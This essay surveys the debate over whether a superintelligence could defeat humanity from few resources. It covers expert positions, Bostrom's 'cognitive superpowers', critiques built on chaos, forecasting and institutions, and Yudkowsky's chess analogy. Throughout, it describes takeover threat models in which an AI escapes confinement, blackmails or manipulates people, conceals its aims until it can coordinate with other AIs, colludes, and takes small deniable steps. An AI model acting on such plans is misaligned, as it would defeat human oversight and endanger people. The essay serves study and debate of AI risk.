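# Could a superintelligence defeat humanity from limited resources, and must anyone be able to say how?

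## What is being claimed

Some AI researchers hold that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people could defeat all of humanity, even if it started with very few resources. It would begin as software running on other people's computers, with no body, land or army. It would face some eight billion people, who own the power stations that keep those computers running and nearly all the money, machines and weapons in the world. Supporters of the claim expect the software to win, and many of them add that a person can know this without knowing how it would happen, much as a spectator can know that a chess program will beat an amateur without knowing its moves.

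Critics dispute both parts of the claim. Some doubt that any amount of intelligence could make up for having almost no other resources. Others ask for a plausible account of how a superintelligence would win, and count the lack of one against the claim.

Whether an AI would ever want to fight people is a separate question, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets aside in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, his 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AI systems that band together to overthrow humanity. That leaves only the question of whether those systems would be strong enough to succeed.

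### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that does much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including planning, persuasion and research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert statements, mentions a stricter definition used by some experts, in which the system surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A system that meets the first definition could out-plan any single general, but it might not out-plan a general staff with its intelligence services and allies. The stricter definition already includes much of what the argument has to prove.

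Defeat means killing, confining or permanently disempowering humanity despite its resistance. Karnofsky stresses that he means defeat literally, and does not include an AI subtly manipulating people or leaving them worse informed.

An AI's starting resources are the computers, money, access, information and human helpers it has when a conflict begins. Intelligence is not counted among these resources because the dispute is over how far it can substitute for them.

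The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world whatever others do. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps, and two of them rely on this idea. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor with a superintelligence to keep control of it and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The "extinction" camp expects the makers to lose control, so that the AI has the advantage instead. Only the "replacement" camp denies that AI will bring military technology that could let one actor prevail over all others. People who fear superintelligence and people who hope to win with it therefore both believe that it brings overwhelming power.

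### Loss of control, conquest and extinction

Writers on the subject often conflate loss of control, conquest and extinction. Humanity loses control of an AI when people can no longer correct it or switch it off, which can happen without a fight. The pathways that Amadori and colleagues collect include some in which a single system suddenly turns on people after a period of cooperation, and others in which people gradually hand over control as AI replaces them in economic, political and social roles. Conquest goes further than loss of control because the AI holds decisive power that people cannot take back, though many or most of them may still be alive. Extinction is the death of everyone.

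Each step needs its own argument. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI (alignment is the work of making an AI's goals match its makers' intentions), separated two of these steps in September 2026, when he joined the company's board. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. He is more cautious about what would follow, saying that in that case "most people could die".

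Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), argues that a little arithmetic shows extinction to be harder than many people believe. One can accept that and still expect conquest, since a conqueror can leave survivors. The physicist and science-fiction writer Shahin Kaveh also focuses on extinction in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), complaining that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and then cover the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. This is a strong criticism of those scenarios but a weaker one of Karnofsky, who would count killing, enslaving or forcibly containing humanity as defeat, because an objection to the first does not rule out the other two.

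The same vagueness affects the figures that researchers give for "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Even a figure for extinction alone, such as the 10% to 20% that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has given, combines the chance that a superintelligence would win with the chances that somebody builds one and that it turns against people. Someone who is sure that a superintelligence would win any war could therefore still give a very low number.

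### Three starting positions

A good deal of the disagreement about limited resources comes from authors who picture different beginnings and do not say so.

Suppose a superintelligence is confined to one program on one server, and its overseers can cut the power and monitor everything that goes in or out. It starts with almost no resources and can do little except talk to its overseers, so a defender of the claim has to show that talk alone, or some flaw in the confinement, would be enough. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers this case. The reviewer imagines that security experts have designed a perfect confinement, and asks whether anyone would stick to it. The reviewer notes, fairly, that people already copy large chunks of AI output and run them unsupervised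 on their own computers. This is a reason to think the system would not stay confined, but it leaves open what the system could do if its owners kept to the plan.

A more generous scenario starts the AI with many copies of itself, internet access and some money. Karnofsky compares this to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. Yudkowsky and Soares start their AI with similar resources. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their AI first gets people to act for it by paying them or by stealing secrets and blackmailing them. Their example of an AI with money is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked for funds to hire a server, and its audience's donations came to more than $50 million in cryptocurrency.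 This shows that people will give money to a program, but authorities weren't hunting Truth Terminal, and a program they were hunting might attract fewer donors and have its accounts frozen.

In the third position, AI already runs much of the economy. Karnofsky thinks this is the likely course of events because using AI is profitable, so companies let it into high-level decisions and it comes to operate vehicles, robots and perhaps military drones. The systems mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow, and wait until they could act together and win. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which avoids isolated attacks on its government because they would fail.

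The claim is hardest to defend for the confined system, which must obtain everything it needs while its opponents watch, and easiest for the AI that runs the economy. In that case people legally own the factories and weapons, but the AI operates them, so a defender of the claim only has to show that the systems could coordinate and protect some of their hardware from shutdown. This case is less useful for judging whether intelligence can replace resources, because people have already handed the resources over, so the test of that idea is the middle position.

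Karnofsky himself gives a reason to doubt this ranking. He thinks restricting AI to a tiny share of the world's computers would in many ways be more dangerous, since a single AI that got loose would find plenty of hardware to copy itself onto and few rivals for it. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". But his worry is about how fast an AI could grow after finding enough security holes to get free, so the idle hardware would not help an AI that never got that far.

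### The argument in premises

Set out in order, the case for the first part of the claim goes like this:

1. An AI could exceed humans by a wide margin in the abilities that matter in a conflict.
2. Such a margin converts into power over people and things.
3. The conversion can start from few resources.
4. Humans would not stop it in time.
5. So a superintelligence would win if it tried.

The argument depends on all of the first four premises. It concerns future systems. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control.

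The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects (1) for the kind of AI that companies now build. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), he describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. He does not believe that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, though he expects them to do a lot of harm. His objection applies only to this design, so it does not rule out a superintelligence built another way. Some defenders think the argument can do with less than (1), because the AIs' advantage could come from numbers and speed. Karnofsky thinks that AIs with roughly human abilities could win if there were enough of them, and Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same of an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human".

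Many critics dispute premise (2). Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict and control. *On thinking about AI risks concretely*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, objects to the reasoning of those who believe in the danger, saying they fail to distinguish capability from power, so that showing capability seems to establish power.

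Kaveh mainly disputes (3) and (4). He writes that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilization takes a long time, and that an AI would have to prepare a synchronized worldwide attack without being caught. These obstacles are greater for an AI that starts with a few rented servers than for one that already runs the ports and factories. On (4), Karnofsky concedes that people would probably see some warning signs. He doubts that they would act on them in time, because in civil wars and revolutions people go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success.

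One critic of the wider case, the reviewer in The Argument, thinks (5) is the strongest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and compares human plans to trap a superintelligence to five-year-olds plotting a cookie raid. The reviewer instead doubts whether anyone will build an AI of that kind, with long-term goals of its own. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, is less persuaded of (5). Its review lists three questions that the book leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity.

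A separate claim is that a person can reasonably believe (5) without knowing the pathway, the sequence of events that leads from the starting position to the outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, illustrates this with a drive to the airport. A visitor whose friend is driving him through a strange city cannot predict the friend's turns, but he can predict that they will arrive if the friend wants to get there and knows the city well enough. Yudkowsky and Soares now make the same point with the chess program Stockfish. They call the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence an "easy call" and the details a "hard call".

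A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone may agree that outcomes are sometimes easier to foresee than the steps towards them and still reject (5), because such a forecast needs evidence that the predicted winner is strong enough at this particular contest. Someone else may accept (5) only because one detailed story convinced them. *On thinking about AI risks concretely* describes how debates between the two sides tend to go. One person proposes a way AI could kill everyone, another explains why it would not work, and the reply is that the objector is missing the point.

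### Where the claim comes from

Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, set out much of the case in 2008. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared that year in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume that Bostrom co-edited. That October he published two short essays on successive days, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. Robin Hanson, an economist, opposed the claim in a long debate with Yudkowsky about the future of AI in late 2008, and titled his concluding essay "What Core Argument?". They debated again in 2011.

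Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known academic form, including a list of the abilities through which an AI might gain power. Karnofsky's 2022 essay shifted the emphasis from an AI's brilliance to the number of AIs, and calculated how many copies of a human-level AI its makers could run. Yudkowsky and Soares then wrote a book for the general public. According to the book's online resources, its sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", addresses questions including how an AI could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer. The book also tells a fictional story of an AI takeover, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer as a forecast.

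The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. According to Fortune (2026), a nearly identical resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI drew 6.1 million in May 2024, and the reach and the political climate had changed since then more than the argument had.

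Newspapers and websites now had to explain to ordinary readers how software could kill them. Axios answered in general terms, listing weapons, attacks on infrastructure and systems that resist shutdown. The Chicago columnist Neil Steinberg wanted specifics, so in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* he asked Google's chatbot Gemini. It replied that an AI pursuing its goal "neutralizes" any people who get in the way, and Steinberg asked again how it would do that.

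## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival now depends more on people than on gorillas. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes this to some capabilities that human brains have and other animals' brains lack. He infers that machines that surpass people in general intelligence could likewise become extremely powerful. Many defenses of premise (2), that a large advantage in ability converts into power over people and things, start from this comparison.

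The comparison with gorillas does not explain how an AI would gain power over people. People gained power over gorillas with axes, guns and fences, and an AI on a rented server has none of these. Bostrom therefore lists six abilities, which he calls "cognitive superpowers", each of which could let an AI use its intelligence to gain control.

### Six abilities

*Superintelligence 8*, a 2014 guide to the chapter for an online reading group, lists six abilities that could give an AI power. Economic productivity earns it money to buy computers and human labor. Hacking lets it take money, machines and infrastructure from their owners, and could also free it from its overseers. Social manipulation means getting people to release the AI, support it or make the choices it prefers, and these people can also do physical work that software without a body can't. Technology research could give it weapons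 and surveillance that its opponents lack. Strategizing is the ability to reach distant goals against opposition, which includes deciding which of the other abilities to use and when. Intelligence amplification, in which the AI improves its own mind, brings in no outside resources but strengthens all the other abilities.

An AI would not need all six at the start. One that was good only at AI research might build its own social skills. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion described the reverse, in which an AI that is brilliant at persuasion gets human researchers to improve it. An AI with only ordinary social skills could probably do the same if it had plenty of money, which it could earn or steal. The possibility that any one strong ability might let an AI gain the others is a large part of the case for starting with little. An AI that rewrites itself might improve quickly,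 while one that depends on hired researchers would improve only as fast as they work.

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Someone who grants that an AI has the strategizing superpower has already granted that it can out-plan every general staff and intelligence service together, and has little left to dispute about whether it could gain power. An AI that is merely much better than the best individual planner might fall well short of that standard, and the claim that such an AI could turn its planning ability into power needs evidence.

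There is some evidence that AI can be economically productive. The founder of a forecasting company told Scott Alexander (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026) that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Such growth eventually slows, because a bettor can win only what other people stake. It might also provoke a reaction. In the *Superintelligence 8* discussion, one participant worried about a trading program that gathered trillions, and another replied that the world would sooner close its stock markets for good than allow this. Wealth gives power only while other people honor it, so an AI would have to turn its money into something harder to cancel before anyone became alarmed.

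Critics especially doubt that greater intelligence would make an AI much better at social manipulation. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman remark that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in one well-known set of persuasion tests had very little to lose, since they only had to say whether they believed a claim or, at most, give a £20 bonus to charity.

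These are good reasons to doubt that an AI could talk any given person into anything. But an AI that can write to millions of people has an easier task, since it can look for the few who will help for pay or out of sympathy. Truth Terminal, for example, did not have to overcome strong resistance from its donors.

### What set people above apes

The comparison with apes supports premise (2) only to the extent that individual intelligence caused human dominance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead attribute that dominance to knowledge, tools and technology. These have changed since ancestral times, they argue, while human bodies and brains have stayed nearly the same.

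Barak and Edelman similarly argue that people are far better than chimpanzees at passing on what they learn, and that this may matter more than the gap in intelligence between one person and one chimpanzee. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on more earlier work, and he need not have been any cleverer. Economic output has grown about 10,000-fold since the scientific revolution, though people still have the same brains that hunter-gatherers had.

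A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion argued that the capabilities of a human 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another replied that Palaeolithic people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. But those people used stone tools, clothing and fire, which parents had to teach their children to make, so the migration doesn't show how much was due to intelligence and how much to culture.

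If humanity's power comes mostly from culture and cooperation, a single superb mind would achieve little by itself. A genius born 50,000 years ago would have died with much the same tools as everyone else in the band. An AI's opponents would also have humanity's accumulated knowledge and the universities, companies and armies that put it to use.

Defenders can answer that an AI does not start in the Stone Age, because its makers train it on a great deal of what people have written. Barak and Edelman supply a calculation that helps this reply. They estimate that a worker takes in about ten pages a day, or some 2 million tokens (word fragments) a year, and that future AI systems will train on about a trillion. At that rate the worker would need 500,000 years to catch up. (They write five million, which is ten times too many.)

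*Superintelligence 8* uses the point about culture to argue that if better transmission of knowledge made humans so powerful, still better transmission ought to be very powerful too. Software may well have more bandwidth than humans, and better storage and retrieval. An engineer can copy a trained AI, with everything it has learned, in minutes, while a child needs years of school to learn what its parents know.

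Training on text does not give an AI the cooperation of existing groups, however. An army works because many people obey officers they recognize, and a stranger who has read all its manuals still does not command it. The AI would have to win over human groups or form its own from copies of itself, and the number of copies depends on how much hardware it can get.

### The elephant and the mouse

Even if intelligence did raise humans above apes, more of it might not have the same effect. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom points to a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity that gave humans spectacular power. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and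 had no such effect. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to a person as a person does to a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains but do not control the lives of mice.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply published by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that Bostrom claims less than Davis says. MIRI argues that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful, and that an AI would need only the same kind of advantage. It adds that the gap between an AI and humans could be far larger than any between two mammals. It quotes Bostrom's estimate that physics permits thinking at least a million times faster than a human brain's, and says that evolution would have had trouble producing such a mind, so we can learn little from its absence in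 nature.

Davis had already addressed the point about speed, writing that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. This is true of a machine working alone, but in a conflict the opponent does not wait. MIRI calculates that a group of AI scientists running at a million times human speed could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 2,700 years in a day.

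Those figures cover only the thinking part of research. MIRI concedes that if a discovery requires a particle accelerator, the resources for building one may limit the AI more than its speed of thought. The reply's most vivid illustration has a similar weakness, because the person in it does not start from limited resources. That person travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and could conceivably become dominant there. The reply therefore makes a strong case that the gap in thinking could be enormous, but a weaker case that most of that gap would translate into power.

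Barak and Edelman offer an explanation of why an increase in intelligence sometimes matters a great deal and sometimes hardly at all. In computing, a machine that passes a certain threshold of complexity can in principle run any program. After that, it is limited by the resources of the whole system, such as memory and time, rather than by the simplicity of its parts. They suggest that humans passed a similar threshold, and that language, printing and the internet have since let people combine into something far more capable than any individual. This would explain why an elephant gains little power from being cleverer than a mouse, since it is still below the threshold. Predictions of an AI takeover assume a second threshold above the human one, and nobody knows whether it exists. If it does not, an AI would have to beat humanity through more hardware, more copies or more speed, rather than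 through a fundamentally different kind of thinking.

### Long plans and short ones

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI that has long-term goals and is far better than people in many fields. They doubt that it would have the large advantage in strategy that a takeover would require. A conflict lasts for years and involves huge numbers of people who are hard to predict. Extra intelligence helps less the further ahead anyone forecasts, until the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.

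Barak and Edelman also think the AI's opponents would be humans with powerful AI tools, not the unaided humans people usually describe. These tools would do short-term jobs whose results people can check on their own merits, such as designing a bridge or writing software. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with AI engineers under a human chief executive and one with AI throughout. They expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage, because most of the benefit comes from the AI engineers, which both firms have.

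Barak and Edelman draw their evidence from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average man, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors scored 1.2 above and economists 1.0. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average.

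This is weaker evidence than it looks. In the same data, scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 for chief executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 for those with 250 or more. All the scores fall within the narrow human range, and people become leaders partly through ambition and connections, which the test did not measure. The data show that running a large company doesn't require brilliance, but they don't show how well a mind far outside the human range would do.

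Two readers raise further problems in comments under the essay. One observes that science also relies on long plans, such as Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman later turned into a proof. The other points out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does.

Their point about tools is harder to dismiss. Defenders might, for instance, use AI to write software with a mathematical proof of its security, which would prevent much of what hacking could achieve. Kraus (2025) adds, in the Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that billions of highly competent AI agents might exist by the time anyone builds a full superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people would not know how to keep those agents on their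 side, and that the agents could collude. Kraus replies that preventing widespread collusion might not require perfect alignment.

Even if the tools stay loyal, the superintelligence could have similar tools of its own, and the advantage would then go to whoever directs them faster and better. Narayanan and Kapoor address speed in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that for the few tasks that need superhuman reactions, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people automate the fast parts with narrow systems and keep control of the whole. That works well for a reactor, because engineers understand its behavior in advance, but an intelligent opponent would look for situations the designers had not foreseen.

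### How quickly a forecast fails

The physics of chaotic systems firmly supports the claim that prediction eventually fails, because small errors in such systems grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), of AI Impacts, analyzes an idealized game of pinball in which a ball bounces without friction among three disks of radius R, set at least a distance L apart.

If two launches differ sideways by a tiny distance d, the curve of a disk of radius R makes the balls hit its surface at angles that differ by at least d/R (in radians), and the rebound doubles that difference. After the balls cross the gap L to the next disk, their paths are at least 2L × d/R apart. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, so N bounces multiply it by at least (2L/R) to the power N. With Heninger's values of 2 cm for R and 5 cm for L, 2L/R is 5.

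Once the error exceeds the radius of a disk, the forecaster can no longer say whether the ball will hit or miss. Better measurement delays this moment only a little:

| Error at launch | Bounce at which the error passes 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 2nd |
| 1 thousandth of a millimeter | 7th |
| The width of an atom | 12th |

Measuring the ball ten million times more precisely makes it possible to predict ten more bounces. Greater precision than that would not help, because under quantum mechanics, fixing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width makes its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game beyond 12 bounces.

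Weather behaves similarly. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) put the limit of useful forecasts at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than local historical averages. If errors in the atmosphere grew fivefold each day, as they do with each bounce in the game, forecasting three days further ahead would require measurements 125 times more precise.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos may also make people partly unpredictable, which would make them harder to manipulate. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but it is not known whether the whole brain does so in a way that affects behavior. The average behavior of a chaotic system is also sometimes predictable when its details are not.

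The limits of predicting wars and elections have to be found by experiment, because nobody has a calculation for them like the one for pinball. Narayanan and Kapoor predict in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit. By July 2026 several AI systems had matched superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts it used dated from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

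A head-to-head contest gave a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a margin too small to show that either side was better. The forecasters had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. AI may have reached a ceiling near the human level, or it may be passing that level as it continues to improve. The change between spring and summer 2026 is too small to show which.

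### Steering instead of forecasting

Good pinball players get high scores even though nobody can forecast the ball. Heninger explains that they avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and aiming for ramps where its path is predictable. A reviewer of the LessWrong version of Heninger's post, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, quotes the essayist Gwern, who says professionals can keep a ball in play for days and are limited mainly by tiredness.

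Suppose the player may reach in and guide the ball by hand, as one commenter there suggests. With measurements accurate to a millimeter, the error grows to 5 millimeters by the next disk. After every bounce, the player measures again and nudges the ball back to within a millimeter of its course. The error never gets much beyond 5 millimeters, so the player can keep the ball going for thousands of bounces, using measurements too imprecise to forecast even two.

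Engineers use the same method on fusion reactors. The hot gas inside is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but fast control systems that don't need much intelligence hold it in place. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball* concludes more generally that speed of control, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* notes that a competent planner would also choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events.

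*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if unpredictability stopped anyone from achieving large goals, it would have stopped people too. The post says that critics who argue from chaos would need to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, which would be very difficult.

These replies show that a takeover need not rest on a plan worked out in every detail years ahead. But an AI can correct its course only if it has some means of influencing events. A confined AI can act only through its overseers, so it has hardly any such means. An AI with money and internet access has some, and one that runs the factories has a great many. Humans can also correct course, and early in a conflict they can intervene far more forcefully than the AI, for example by switching off a data center. A fast AI with weak means would then face slower people with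 strong ones, and the principle that speed can substitute for strength doesn't settle how much speed would be enough.

Correcting mistakes also depends on surviving them. A pinball player whose nudge goes slightly wrong can fix it at the next bounce. An AI hiding from its opponents may give itself away with a single error and then have to deal with people who know what it is. This gives it a reason to take small, deniable steps and put off irreversible ones.

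### Slow institutions

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) develops Kapoor and Narayanan's case further. The three expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and the risk to patients. They oppose the view, which they attribute to heads of AI companies and even some of the industry's strongest critics, that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

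They do not regard the obstacles as permanent, and ask how institutions could make drug testing faster. Some of these obstacles would not hold back an AI that was fighting humanity. A drug company waits for approval because the law requires it to, but a hostile AI would not seek approval. It would still need time to build and test physical things. It would also depend on banks to pass on its payments, firms to sell it hardware and employees to carry out instructions, and any of them might be slow, ask questions or refuse.

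Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Overthrowing humanity is an open-ended task, so success in mathematics or programming is poor evidence of strategic ability.

The pace of institutional change matters most in the scenario where an AI already runs much of the economy. If companies, ports and armies take decades to hand decisions over to AI, a superintelligence that arrives sooner would control much less at the start.

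## Knowing who will win without knowing how

Critics of premise (2) mostly doubt that an AI could carry out the steps a takeover would need, such as winning people over or planning years ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of Stockfish, a program that plays chess far better than any human. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book, they write that they could easily predict that Stockfish would beat them, but not which moves it would make, since that would take someone at least as good at chess as Stockfish.

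They likewise argue that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, it becomes harder to predict exactly what it will do but easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

### Kasparov and a random imitator

Yudkowsky worked out the argument in two essays from October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises* he imagines playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he cannot predict every move Kasparov will make. If he could, he could play those moves himself and would be at least as good. But he can still guess that Kasparov will prefer a standard opening to an eccentric one and will not allow an immediate checkmate, so he can give each legal move a probability.

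He supposes these probabilities are well calibrated, which means the moves he rates at 10% are played about one time in ten. Calibration alone takes no skill. In a position with 37 legal moves, someone who knows nothing about strategy can be calibrated by giving each move a probability of 1/37, because exactly one of them will be played.

Yudkowsky then imagines a computer that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he assigns to Kasparov's moves. His forecast of the next move would be the same for both opponents, but he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer, because it would sometimes play moves he considers terrible. If the computer made a move he had thought very unlikely, he would be pleased, because it would probably be a blunder. The same move from Kasparov would worry him, because Kasparov had probably noticed something he had missed.

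Yudkowsky later named this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about a human with artificially heightened intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected the idea, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky used to explain his ideas, people in this state become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. The entry repeats the thought experiment with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates that move above all the others, so an unexpected choice suggests the move is better than it looked.

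### Known rules, unknown consequences

At first these beliefs look inconsistent. The rules of chess are public, and the moves determine who wins. If someone gave a probability to every move in every possible position, they could multiply the probabilities along each game to get the probability of that game, then add up the probabilities of the games Kasparov wins to get his chance of winning. Yudkowsky's move probabilities are the same for Kasparov and for the random computer, so this calculation would give them the same chance.

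Nobody can do this sum, because there are too many possible games. As Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them, and a stronger player knows more of what follows. Yudkowsky guesses single moves from his own weak grasp of the game, but he bases his belief about the result on Kasparov's record of beating strong players. If he could finish the sum, his guesses would imply that Kasparov plays like a careless amateur. He would do better to trust the record and conclude that his guesses were poor.

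*Belief in Intelligence* uses another match to explain what it means to believe that someone is skilled. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same move for either of them in any position. He can still believe that Kasparov is better, which means thinking the game is more likely to end in a position where Kasparov has won than in one where Mr. G has. If Mr. G kept winning, that belief would turn out to be wrong.

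A commenter on *SEQ RERUN Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that there is nothing special about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but in 1,000 tosses the number of heads will fall between 450 and 550 more than 99% of the time, and the coin isn't intelligent. Uncertain steps do often lead to a predictable total, but the coin forecast follows from the probabilities of the single tosses. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes this distinction with a pinball machine, where the chances at each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will end up. The chances of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because the forecaster also has to know that he is trying to.

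Unpredictable moves are not enough to show that an opponent is strong. A commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* points out that an opponent who moves completely at random is also unpredictable, and will lose.

A stronger player's moves don't have to be mysterious. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess without studying human games. The post reports that AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and that experts can usually explain why its chosen move was a good candidate. It won by doing familiar things, such as controlling the center and protecting its king, more consistently than people do. Critics therefore have a fair reply to the Stockfish argument: they can accept that nobody could list a superintelligence's exact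 moves and still ask what kind of moves would win. A response to the post suggests that chess may be too simple a guide, and that the lesson might change as one moves from very simple games to chess, then to the richer game of Go, and beyond.

### How sure a chess forecast can be

Chess players can put a number on their confidence because they have Elo ratings, which measure playing strength relative to other players. The ratings give each player an expected score, which is the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. For a player rated D points below the opponent, the formula is:

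expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

| Rating gap D | 10^(D/400) | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 700 | about 56 | about 1 in 57 |
| 2,449 | about 1.3 million | about 1 in 1.3 million |

A player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A player rated 2400 has an expected score of about 0.76 against one rated 2200, the same as an 1800 player has against a 1600 player (*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, 2026).

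The largest gap in the table is between an amateur and a chess program. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal puts their own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish 14's at 3549. Draws count too, so an expected score of 1 in 1.3 million does not mean one win in 1.3 million games. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the example of Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating of 2882 is the human record. Against a version of Stockfish rated 3700, the formula gives him about one point in 112 games, which would probably come from two draws, according to the post.

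The formula predicts the results of real chess games fairly well at ordinary rating gaps. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) found that with a gap of 100 points, the stronger player won 70% of the games that weren't drawn. The formula predicts an average score of 0.64 for that player, which agrees if about 30% of games are draws. In the same collection, a player rated 1551 beat one rated 2573. The weaker player's expected score at that gap is about 1 in 360, so a large collection should contain a few such upsets.

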